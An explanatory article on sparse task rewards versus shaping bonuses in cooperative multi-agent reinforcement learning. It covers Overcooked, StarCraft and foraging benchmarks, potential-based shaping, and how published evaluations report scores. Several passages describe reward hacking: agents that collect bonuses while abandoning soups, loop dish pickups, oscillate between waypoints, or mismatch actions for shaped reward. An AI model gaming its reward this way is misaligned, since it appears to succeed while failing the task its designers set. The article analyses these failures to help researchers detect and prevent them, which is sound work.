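# Sparse and shaped rewards as measures of cooperation between learning agents

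## Sparse and shaped rewards in cooperative tasks

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs, called agents, to do a task together by trial and error. At each step the agents receive a number, the reward, and over many attempts they adjust their behaviour to collect more of it. A sparse reward, or task reward, arrives only when the team completes the task or a whole unit of it, such as delivering one soup. A shaping bonus is an extra reward for an intermediate step, such as putting an onion in a pot. Designers add bonuses to make learning easier, but a team can earn a high bonus total while completing very little of the task.

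Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, illustrates the problem. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test how well agents coordinate with people. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists the usual reward values. A delivered soup is worth 20 points. The bonuses are 3 points for each ingredient that goes into a pot, 5 for taking a finished soup out of its pot, and 3 for fetching a dish that the cooks need. Suppose two cooks put twelve onions in pots, fetch four dishes and pick up four cooked soups, but deliver only one and leave the other three on a counter. They earn 36 + 12 + 20 = 68 points in bonuses for the intermediate steps and 20 for the delivery, so the bonuses make them look capable even though they served only one soup.

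In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained pairs of cooking agents on the standard bonuses. The agents made 407 deliveries in 150 test runs, all of them soups with no delivery value.

### Policies, returns and partners

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the task, which in Overcooked usually lasts 400 time steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, most algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Carroll and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a soup delivered 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of its value. When researchers test a trained team, they commonly add up the rewards without discounting.

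In a fully cooperative task, the agents share the task reward, regardless of who took the last step. In Overcooked, for example, both cooks are rewarded when one of them serves a soup. Bonuses need not be shared. By default, Overcooked gives them to the cook who acted, but a designer may split them instead. Credit allocation is the rule that determines who gets a bonus for a step to which several agents contributed.

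Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the combined reward at each step as

reward = sparse reward + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the step, such as whether a cook has just put an onion in a pot, and each w is the weight on that feature, which is 3 in this example. Over an episode, the first term adds up to the sparse return and the remaining terms add up to the bonus return. The total return is the sum of the two. Papers use "shaped reward" for both the bonus return and the total return, so readers have to check which one a table or graph shows. In the kitchen above, the bonus return is 68 and the total return is 88.

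Scores also depend on which agents play together. In self-play, agents play with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, they play with partners that trained separately. For two-player teams, Powell and colleagues pair one agent from each of two teams, then pair the remaining two agents, and average the two returns. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without further training. Agents that train together can settle on conventions that a new partner does not share, so a high self-play return may disappear when the partner changes.

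### Why completion alone is hard to learn from

Training on the task reward alone, without bonuses, can be difficult even if that reward is what designers care about. Learning starts from more or less random behaviour and reinforces whatever led to reward, so there is nothing to reinforce until the first reward arrives.

To deliver their first soup, two cooks must put three onions in the same pot and let the soup cook for 20 steps, and then one of them must fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Each cook chooses among six actions at every step, which makes 36 combinations per step for the pair, and nearly all long sequences of these combinations end without a delivered soup. More generally, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* that successful coordination is often only a tiny part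 of what a team could do, so trial and error rarely finds it.

Finding the reward once is also not enough for the agents to learn from it. Two cooks take up to 800 actions between them in a 400-step episode, and a single reward of 20 does not show which of those actions earned it. A cook who passed an onion across a counter may have been essential or may have been in the way. The partner is also learning, so an action that helped earlier in training may not help later.

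Urgun and Gungor trained pairs of agents on the task reward alone in two Overcooked kitchens, five times in each, and the average return was 0.0 in both. Each run lasted only about 410,000 steps, and the agents might have made a soup by chance in a much longer run. The same number of steps was enough for a shorter task, a food-gathering game in which two agents only need to walk to the same item and pick it up at the same moment. There, the task reward alone brought the team to 0.704 out of a possible 1, though results varied widely between runs.

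Even that game becomes hard on a larger map. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) includes 11-by-11 versions in which every competing method earned zero throughout training.

Agents can still learn to cooperate from sparse reward alone. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, gave agents a single goal, such as defeating all opponents, and no bonuses. Their method treats whatever situation the team reached as if it had been the goal, so the agents learn how to reach that situation even when they fail. It produced wins in four StarCraft battles in which the comparison methods produced none. Bonuses are therefore a convenience, though one most designers understandably choose, and training a team without them avoids the problem of two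 competing scores.

### Overcooked

The research version of Overcooked is a small grid with onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots and a serving counter. An agent can move in four directions, wait, or interact with the square it faces. The kitchen's layout largely determines what kind of cooperation the task requires.

In Forced Coordination, the room is divided by a counter that the cooks cannot cross. One cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots, so they have to pass everything over the counter. Neither can serve a soup alone. Researchers call this required cooperation.

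Counter Circuit is a loop around a long central counter. One cook can carry onions around it to the pots, and so can run the whole kitchen alone. Passing onions over the counter to the other cook is quicker, but Carroll and colleagues describe this strategy as non-obvious, and the rules don't require the agents to find it.

Carroll and colleagues introduced the bonuses in the same 2019 paper to speed up training. They rewarded agents for placing an onion in a pot, for picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and for picking up a soup with a dish. They then annealed the bonuses, reducing them linearly to zero as training went on. If the bonuses reach zero at step H, then at an earlier step t they are worth a fraction 1 − t/H of their original value. For agents trained in self-play, H was 2.5 million steps in four of the five kitchens and 3.5 million in the fifth. A bonus that started at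 3 points for placing an onion would have been worth 1.5 halfway to step H, and after step H only soups counted.

These values have since become close to standard. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still uses 20, 3, 3 and 5, with a potato as the ingredient. But the values are chosen by designers rather than set by the rules of the game. Powell and colleagues let each weight vary between 0 and 10, and included bonuses for just standing near a pot or a dish dispenser.

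Not every study has adopted annealing. Urgun kept the bonuses at constant weight throughout training, while noting that they decay in the reference configuration of JaxMARL, the software library used for those experiments. The choice affects how to interpret the final scores. Agents trained with constant bonuses are still optimizing the total return, bonuses included, when training ends, so if putting onions in pots is an easier way to earn reward than delivering soups, they have no incentive to stop. With annealed bonuses, a team that never learns to deliver ends up earning nothing, so the failure shows in its training score as well as in its soup count. Potential-based shaping, a special form of bonus, is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, but fixed bonuses for events like these do not have that form.

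### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is controlled by its own agent, which sees only what is near that unit. The game's scripted AI controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents.

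Winning usually takes some teamwork. Units do better if they concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, and better still if they don't waste shots on an enemy that is about to die anyway. Agents have to work this out from partial views and without a commander.

The benchmark's goal is to maximize the win rate, the share of battles won, but the default training reward combines the damage the team inflicts, the enemies it kills and a bonus for victory. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) gives the default amounts as 10 for each kill and 200 for killing all enemies, on top of the damage. Damage to an enemy's shields counts as well as damage to its health, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, and the units of one StarCraft race can regenerate their shields.

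Researchers scale StarCraft rewards so that the most a team can earn in an episode is about 20, according to *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A return of 20 therefore means a nearly perfect battle in StarCraft but only a single soup in Overcooked, so raw returns from the two tasks are not comparable.

Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a sparse option, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but they encourage training with the default so that results are comparable. Their main evaluation measure is still the win rate, which they estimate by pausing training every 10,000 steps to run 32 test battles. The benchmark therefore used separate scores for training and evaluation from the beginning. A later reimplementation, SMAX, separates the two more cleanly. As Urgun describes it, the task reward is 1 for eliminating all enemies with at least one ally alive, so its average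 over episodes is the win rate, and the built-in bonus for reducing enemy health is a separate term.

### Level-Based Foraging

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can load an item only if the levels of those loading it at the same time add up to at least the item's level. In the general game, an agent with a high enough level can load food alone. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include a fully cooperative variant in which each item's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so all of them must load it together.

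Agents receive a reward only for collecting food. The share of agent i for one item is

(level of the food × level of agent i) ÷ (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels)

Urgun and Gungor used two agents of level 1 and three items of level 2, so for each item, an agent earns (2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 2) = 1/6 and the pair earns 1/3. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) that the formula makes the returns of all agents sum to 1 when the team clears the grid.

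This reward is sparse, but it is given for each piece of food collected, so the average may not show how often a team finishes. The pairs that reached 0.704 on the task reward alone cleared all the food in only 46% of their episodes. The completion rate is therefore worth asking for even when a paper reports only task reward.

Search and timing make the task difficult. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that on large grids, the agents first have to explore together to find a target and then consume it simultaneously. An agent that arrives early and tries to load gets nothing. The standard reward includes no bonus for getting closer, so designers who want one have to add it. Urgun and Gungor added a bonus for moving towards the nearest food, but the food nearest to one agent is not always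 the nearest to its partner.

### Steps, completion and coordination

A score from any of these tasks might be taken as a measure of progress on the steps, completion of the task, or coordination, meaning that the agents' actions fit together. Bonus return tracks the steps that someone chose to reward. Sparse return, win rate and the share of food collected track completion. The standard versions of the three tasks have no separate score for coordination, and researchers generally infer it from the other scores.

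Carroll and colleagues explicitly used the return over 400 steps as a proxy for coordination ability, reasoning that a team needs good coordination to score highly in their kitchens. This inference is well founded in Forced Coordination, where a soup can be delivered only if one cook passes something across the counter and the other uses it. A delivered soup is weaker evidence of how smoothly the cooks worked together.

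The proxy is weaker in other kitchens, as the researchers' own training runs show. When they trained agents alongside a competent program that imitated human play, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and let the imitator earn the reward alone. The team delivered soups and its return rose, even though one of the two cooks contributed little. To avoid this, the researchers had to begin training with self-play, except in Forced Coordination, where the team can't make soup if either cook is idle.

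Failure can also be misleading. Two foragers that converge on the same item but run out of time one step short receive the same task reward as a pair that wandered at random. A bonus for approaching food would distinguish the two pairs, but it would also reward an agent for walking to an item its partner never visited. It is therefore unclear how much a record of steps and completed tasks can reveal about whether the agents were working together.

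## What the form of a shaping bonus guarantees

A designer can check before any training whether a bonus could rank a worse team above a better one. With the usual Overcooked values, it can. The cooks who delivered one soup and left three on a counter had a total return of 88. Suppose another pair makes only two soups and delivers both. Each soup earns 17 points in bonuses (three onions, a dish and a pickup) and 20 for the delivery, so this pair's total return is 74, which is 14 points lower even though it delivered twice as many soups.

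Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how the designer calculates the bonus, and one form rules it out in every task.

### Potential-based shaping

The form comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

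F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agents train with. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a positive bonus, and moving back costs the agents what they gained.

Consider an episode of T steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Discounting multiplies the bonus at step t by γᵗ, so the discounted bonus return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

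The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call telescoping, and only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agents do. With a fixed starting state, this sum is the same for every policy, so total discounted return ranks policies exactly as discounted sparse return does. The same is true with random starting states, as long as the policy doesn't influence them.

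In the kitchen, let the potential be 3 for every onion in a pot or in an undelivered soup, plus 3 for every dish out of the dispenser, plus 5 for every soup out of its pot. A finished soup in its dish then has a potential of 17, equal to the sum of its event bonuses. With γ = 1 for simplicity, the cooks collect 17 points while preparing a soup. When they serve it, the soup leaves the kitchen, the potential falls by 17, and they receive 20 − 17 = 3. Their total is still the 20 points for the delivery, but they receive 17 of them early. If they leave the soup on a counter, they lose the 17 points when the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode.

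| | One soup served, three left on a counter | Two soups served, none left |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse return | 20 | 40 |
| Total return, event bonuses | 88 | 74 |
| Total return, potential-based bonuses | 20 | 40 |
| Total return, potential-based bonuses, final potential not set to zero | 71 | 40 |

As a side effect, the bonus return no longer measures progress, because it equals −Φ(s₀) however well the agents play. Anyone who wants to know how many onions reached the pots has to count them separately.

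### What breaks the guarantee in practice

The last row of the table shows the effect of a common mistake, which is failing to set the potential of the final state to zero. Overcooked stops after 400 steps, whatever is on the counters. With this mistake, the worse team keeps the 51 points for its three abandoned soups and again scores higher than the better team.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a smaller example. An agent chooses between two final states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final bonus to zero, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the agent keeps the potential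 it had built up just before the end. The solution is to set the final state's potential to zero. The final bonus then becomes −Φ(s_(T−1)), which cancels the potential the agent had built up. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

Limiting the size of a bonus can also prevent the cancellation. Urgun and Gungor clip each cook's shaping reward to between −8 and 8 per step, which is a sensible precaution when a language model writes the reward programs. But if a potential-based bonus deducted 17 points from the server for delivering a soup, the clip would reduce the deduction to 8, and the cooks would keep 9 points for each soup.

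Logs create a different problem, since they often add up rewards without discounting. The potentials then no longer cancel exactly. Each intermediate state contributes γΦ on arrival and −Φ on departure, so the sum is

γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_(T−1))]

The last term lowers the logged score of a team that spends time in promising states. Suppose γ is 0.99 and two cooks deliver two soups for a reward of 40, but for 300 of the 400 steps the kitchen also holds half-made soups with a total potential of 17. The term is then −0.01 × 17 × 300 = −51, so the cooks' logged score is at most 40 − 51 = −11, while a pair that stood still would score 0. Training is unaffected because the agents learn from discounted rewards, but anyone choosing between the pairs by logged score would pick the one that stood still. Programmers can check their code by adding up the discounted bonuses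 in each of a few random episodes, since every sum should equal −Φ(s₀).

Even a correct potential preserves only the ranking by discounted sparse return, which can differ from the ranking by soups served. With γ = 0.99, a team that delivers one soup at step 50 earns a discounted 12.1 points, while a team that delivers two soups, at steps 390 and 399, earns less than 0.8. These figures include no shaping bonus, so discounting alone puts the first team ahead.

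### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for Nash equilibria, joint policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In a task with one shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but worse ones can be equilibria too. For example, if one forager always heads for a distant item that needs two agents, its partner may do best to go there as well, even if another item is closer to both.

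Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. Their argument fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent task in which the bonuses shift every return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). If it could not gain by deviating without the bonuses, it cannot gain by deviating with them, and the same reasoning applies to each agent. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the result with a separate potential for each agent and describes the potential-based form as both necessary and sufficient.

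Which equilibrium the agents reach can still change, as a stag hunt shows. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs for each hunter:

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter chooses stag | 4 | 1 |
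| Hunter chooses hare | 3 | 3 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to stag gets 1 instead of 3.

If the game ended as soon as both hunters had chosen, potential-based shaping could not influence the outcome, because with a final potential of zero, all four combinations of choices would earn the same bonus. So in this example, the hunters first walk to their hunting grounds and then hunt. The state in which both have reached the stag has a potential of 8, and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, hunters who go for the stag together each receive 8 on arrival and 4 − 8 = −4 after the hunt. Their total is still 4 and the other payoffs are unchanged, so both equilibria remain.

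Now suppose each hunter learns by keeping an estimate of the value of each choice and each intermediate state, with all estimates starting at 0. After every step, it moves the estimate for what it just did halfway towards the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the state it reached. The hunters practise by going through the four combinations twice, in the order stag–stag, stag–hare, hare–stag, hare–hare. After that, each always makes the choice with the higher estimate.

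Without shaping, the estimates after practice are 0.75 for stag and 1.125 for hare, so both hunters choose hare, never try the stag again and keep receiving 3. With shaping, they receive 8 as soon as they reach the stag together, before they have fully learned about the −4 that follows. After practice, the estimate is 2.25 for stag and still 1.125 for hare, so both choose stag. The estimate for stag then settles at 4, the true payoff.

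Devlin and Kudenko found the same effect in a slightly larger game. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which ends in a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, both agents must pick the same action to earn 10, and they lose 10 if their actions differ. Each version ran 100 times, for 100,000 episodes per run. Without shaping, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching actions raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatched actions reduced it to 0%. Agents given the second potential learned to take the safe path rather than mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. They settled on that path after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping. A fast, stable learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a potential was well chosen.

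The requirement of zero potential at the end matters in this game too. Grześ considers a version that stops after two steps. With γ = 1, if the mismatched state keeps a potential of M and all other states have zero, mismatching is worth M − 10. When M exceeds 20, this is more than the 10 for matching, and shaping creates an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

In the stag hunt, the potential works by changing the hunters' early estimates, so its effect may fade if they keep experimenting. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens when one hunter at a time reconsiders and usually, but not always, chooses the action with the higher payoff. With frequent mistakes, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting stag together and 43% hunting hare together. With very rare mistakes, the pair hunts hare together more than 99.99% of the time, because a hunter loses much more by choosing stag when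 the partner chooses hare than by choosing hare when the partner chooses stag. If hunters compare complete payoffs in this way, a potential-based bonus makes no difference, since it adds the same constant to each payoff.

Some designers want the potential to change during training, for instance as they learn which states are promising. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out that earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential, and they extend the bonus to one that depends on time: F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reaches s and s′. The sum of the bonuses still telescopes, because on leaving a state the agent gives up the same amount it was credited with on arrival. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses this form to turn changing scores of each agent's contribution into bonuses for cooperating agents.

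The same condition applies to annealing. The potentials in a potential-based bonus cancel within each episode if its weight changes only between episodes, but there is a small remainder if the weight falls between arriving in a state and leaving it.

### Event bonuses and loops

Urgun and Gungor note that most shaping in practice consists of event bonuses, which lack this guarantee. The weakness of these bonuses is easiest to see when agents can repeat the event.

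Suppose every dish pickup earns 3 points, without Overcooked's condition that a dish is needed. A cook can pick up a dish, put it on the counter and pick it up again. Each loop takes two steps and earns 3 points, so a 400-step episode yields 600. A pair that delivers a soup every 50 steps earns 8 × 37 = 296, bonuses included. The loop is still worth more with discounting. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 148 points, while the eight soups are worth at most 92, assuming all 37 points for each soup arrive at the start of its 50 steps.

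Suppose the bonus is replaced with a potential of 3 while the cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise. Picking up the dish then earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97, and putting it down earns 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3. The second amount comes one step later, so its discounted value is −2.97 and the loop earns nothing. Without discounting, the logged rewards would total −0.03 per loop, or −6 over the episode.

A designer can therefore test a proposed bonus by looking for loops. In the undiscounted case, the bonuses along any path back to its starting state must add up to zero (Brown University course slides, 2024). Short loops to check include picking an object up and putting it down, or damaging a StarCraft unit whose shields regenerate. The full recipe is also a loop, because the kitchen can return to its initial state after a delivery. The standard bonuses add up to 17 points along that loop, so they fail the test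 even when every step was useful.

A bonus that fails the test can still reward agents most for doing the task. Suppose it takes c steps to make a soup and d more to deliver it and return. Ignoring discounting and limits on counter space, cooks who abandon every soup earn 17/c points per step, and cooks who deliver earn 37/(c + d). Abandoning soups earns more points only if d is greater than 20c/17. If a soup takes 40 steps to make, delivering it and returning would have to take more than 47, which is unlikely in a small kitchen. The standard bonuses can therefore rank a one-soup team above a two-soup team, as at the start of this section, and still reward delivery more than abandoning every soup. A designer has to repeat this calculation for each shortcut, including ones that are easy to overlook, such as cooking soups with a single onion.

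A potential-based bonus removes the need for such calculations, and Ng and colleagues showed that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the condition differently. A bonus leaves the best policies unchanged for every possible task reward exactly when all policies are equally good under the bonus alone. If agents trained only on the bonuses could get better at collecting them, the bonuses would change the best policy for some task reward, though not necessarily the one the designer has in mind.

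### When one reward can stand in for another

A designer might not need the two rankings to be identical. It may be enough that the total return never puts two teams in the wrong order, even if it ties some teams whose sparse returns differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if one policy can be better than another under the first reward but worse under the second.

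They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and bedroom is safe by this definition, because the robot never scores higher with fewer clean rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

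In this example the robot either cleans a room or does not, so it has only eight policies. Most learning agents instead choose actions with probabilities that can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards over such policies are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because the theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities.

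The reason is that a team's return is an average over episodes. Suppose the best team under both rewards delivers five soups without waste, for a sparse return of 100 and a total return of 185, and the worst team does nothing and earns 0 on both. Compare the wasteful team, with 20 and 88, to a team that flips a weighted coin before each episode, playing like the best team 30% of the time and doing nothing otherwise. The coin-flipping team averages a sparse return of 30, which is higher than the wasteful team's, and a total return of 55.5, which is lower. Such a mixture exists whenever a team's return is a different fraction of the way from worst to best under the two rewards. The theorem extends the conclusion to agents that cannot flip a coin at the start and remember the result.

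According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies identically in a fixed environment only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Together, the two results imply that any other bonus reverses the order of at least one pair of policies, unless one of the rewards scores every policy the same.

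The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a single decision-maker. A central controller of both cooks meets the last assumption, but two cooks who choose independently have fewer joint policies available, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. For any finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there are always two rewards that rank the list somewhat differently without reversing the order of any two policies. An evaluator comparing five finished teams may therefore find that total and sparse return never conflict, but this shows little about the policies that further training could produce.

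Even if a reversed pair exists, agents may not find it. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training with deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### A changed optimum and incomplete learning

A team may collect many bonuses but complete few tasks for one of two reasons. The bonus may have changed which policy is best, so the agents are doing what the training reward favours. Or the bonus may have left the best policy unchanged, but learning stopped at a poor one.

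Both occurred in Devlin and Kudenko's game. With the misleading potential, the agents settled for the safe path's reward of 9, although the best available reward was still 10. In another version, the researchers gave fixed bonuses of 10 for taking the risky path, 30 for reaching the mismatched state and 5 for returning to the start. Excluding the 5 points, which every episode earns, mismatching was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, matching 10 + 10 = 20 and the safe path 9. The agents learned to mismatch, which earned the most shaped reward but lost 10 points of task reward each time.

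To tell whether the bonus is the problem or learning stopped too early, a designer can write a simple program that completes the task competently and score it with the training reward, including bonuses and discounting. If the program completes more tasks than the trained team but earns less training reward, the bonus is the problem. Longer training is then likely to make matters worse, and the designer should change the bonus, for example by giving it a potential-based form or by annealing it to zero. If the program does better on both scores, learning stopped too early, at least compared with the program. The bonus might still favour some other shortcut that neither the program nor the trained team uses.

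Agents that perform poorly as a team may need more training, or they may be stuck at an inferior equilibrium. One test is to hold one agent's policy fixed and continue training the other, then swap them. If neither improves alone, both probably have to change together. Garrido-Merchán argues that more data or a larger network will not move independent learners from hare to stag, and recommends methods that make them more forgiving of a partner's early mistakes. More exploration can help in some tasks. *ARMS* (2026), which introduces an automatic shaping method for teams with sparse rewards, reports evidence that it reduces premature convergence to poor behaviour.

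A potential-based bonus does not change the optimum, provided the final potential is zero, but it does not ensure that agents learn well. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem concerns the task with its shaped reward, not any particular learning algorithm. When the potential changes over time, for instance, a neural network that estimates future rewards has to follow a moving target. Designers still have to train agents with and without a given potential to find out whether it speeds up learning or slows it down.

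## How published evaluations record the two scores

Researchers who train a team with bonuses have to decide which score to use when choosing the version of the team to keep, and which score to publish. They may keep the bonuses constant or shrink them during training, and they may or may not count them in the final test. Published evaluations differ on all of these points, and readers often can't tell from a graph's label which choices the researchers made.

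### One label, several scores

In DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, the use_shaped_reward setting determines whether the Overcooked reward includes bonuses. *jax aht*, a library for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, automatically logs returned_episode_returns, the sum of whatever reward the environment supplies. According to the documentation, this sum includes bonuses if the environment's reward does. Two graphs of "episode return" for the same Overcooked kitchen can therefore measure different things.

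Papadopoulos and colleagues included both sparse and shaped rewards in the software for their 2025 benchmark. Sparse reward is the default, and they used it for their Overcooked experiments. At the usual 20 points per soup, their scores convert directly into soups. They tested 11 algorithms in Cramped Room, a small kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way. Three algorithms averaged at least 280 points, or 14 soups, per episode, while six averaged less than 1 point. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks share a ring-shaped path, they tested ten algorithms, and none averaged more than 0.13 points, or about one soup in 150 episodes, after 100 million training steps.

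These scores don't show how far the failing teams got. Evaluators can still record the progress of a team trained on sparse reward alone by counting onions and dishes without giving points for them.

A task described as sparse-reward may still use a shaped reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues list Pressure Plate, in which agents stand on plates to open doors for each other, among their sparse-reward tasks. But the reward at every step depends on how far each agent is from its own plate, so a team can improve its score by moving closer to the plates without ever reaching the treasure at the end.

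### Training on one score and testing on another

Samvelyan and colleagues judge StarCraft teams by win rate, although their default training reward includes bonuses for damage and kills. The training return would be a poor substitute for win rate. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents acting at random earn about 10 of the possible 20 points in the battle of 27 marines against 30. Nearly all of those points come from damage and kills.

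Rutherford and colleagues reimplemented the StarCraft tasks as SMAX, in which half of the maximum return always comes from reducing enemy health and half from winning. This makes returns easier to compare between battles of different sizes, but the win rate still can't be inferred from the return. A team that always removes 90% of the enemy's health but never wins earns 45% of the maximum, the same average as a team that wins 45% of its battles and does no damage in the others.

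*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) separates training from testing more strictly. Its agents play Level-Based Foraging, and a language model proposes bonuses for steps such as approaching food or being ready to collect it together. The agents receive these bonuses only during training, and all published results use only the original reward for collecting food.

They need a fixed measure because the bonuses can change partway through a run. At two points in training, they copy the current team, train the copies briefly with different bonuses, and compare them with a copy that keeps the old bonuses. A new set of bonuses replaces the old only if it produces a stable improvement in the sparse return. Comparing the copies by training return would be meaningless, since a copy could score higher just because its bonuses were larger.

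A test without bonuses can also show that a bonus did harm. On a 10-by-10 map with one food item, agents using the learning algorithm QMIX reached a maximum sparse return of 0.85 when trained without bonuses and 0.76 when trained with a fixed set of bonuses. The difference is small, equal to the standard deviation of the runs with bonuses (0.09), but a graph of total return might not have shown it at all.

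Wu and colleagues report both the average and the maximum sparse return during training. On an 8-by-8 map with one food item, all four of their QMIX methods reached a maximum of 1.00. The average was 0.47 without bonuses and 0.83 with adaptive bonuses, so the adaptive method reached the maximum sooner. However, the average covers only the copies they kept. In the standard set-up, they trained candidates for 5.1 million steps and short test branches for another 4.2 million to produce a run of 2.05 million steps, while the agents without bonuses trained for 2.05 million steps in total. The average therefore measures how quickly the selected path improved, but not how much training it took to find that path.

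*ARMS*, by contrast, plots a reward for intermediate steps. Its agents travel repeatedly to assigned goals on a grid and have to avoid collisions. An agent earns 0.01 points whenever it enters a waypoint on its planned route. To make learning harder, the researchers withhold these points and release them every 20 steps. They call this a sparse reward, but it is a delayed reward for intermediate steps and includes no points for reaching a goal. The learning curves show the waypoint reward before the delay is applied.

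The researchers also count goals reached, which reveals a failure that the reward does not show. With 16 independently learning agents, the ARMS method raised the accumulated waypoint reward from 1,213 to 2,156, but in tests the whole team reached only 0.002 goals per time step, or about one goal in every two 256-step episodes. The researchers explain that agents can collect waypoint reward by moving back and forth instead of travelling to their goals. When they made the agents explore more during training, the team reached about eight goals per episode, though results varied widely between tests. They note that the final reward may be lower with more exploration, so choosing the exploration setting by reward could have favoured the team that reached fewer goals.

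The ARMS evaluation also counts collisions separately. On unfamiliar maps, 16 agents trained with ARMS had 1.96 collisions per time step, compared with 2.88 for agents trained without extra shaping. This is useful but incomplete evidence of coordination, because agents that stand still also avoid collisions. The evaluation reports goal counts only for ARMS teams on the map they trained on, so it is unclear whether these teams also reach more goals than the others.

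Scores are even harder to record in tests with unfamiliar partners, because agents in the same episode may have trained on different rewards. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) creates test partners with particular habits by giving one player bonuses for chosen events, while the other players receive only the original game reward. Each return logged from such an episode has to be labelled with the player it belongs to.

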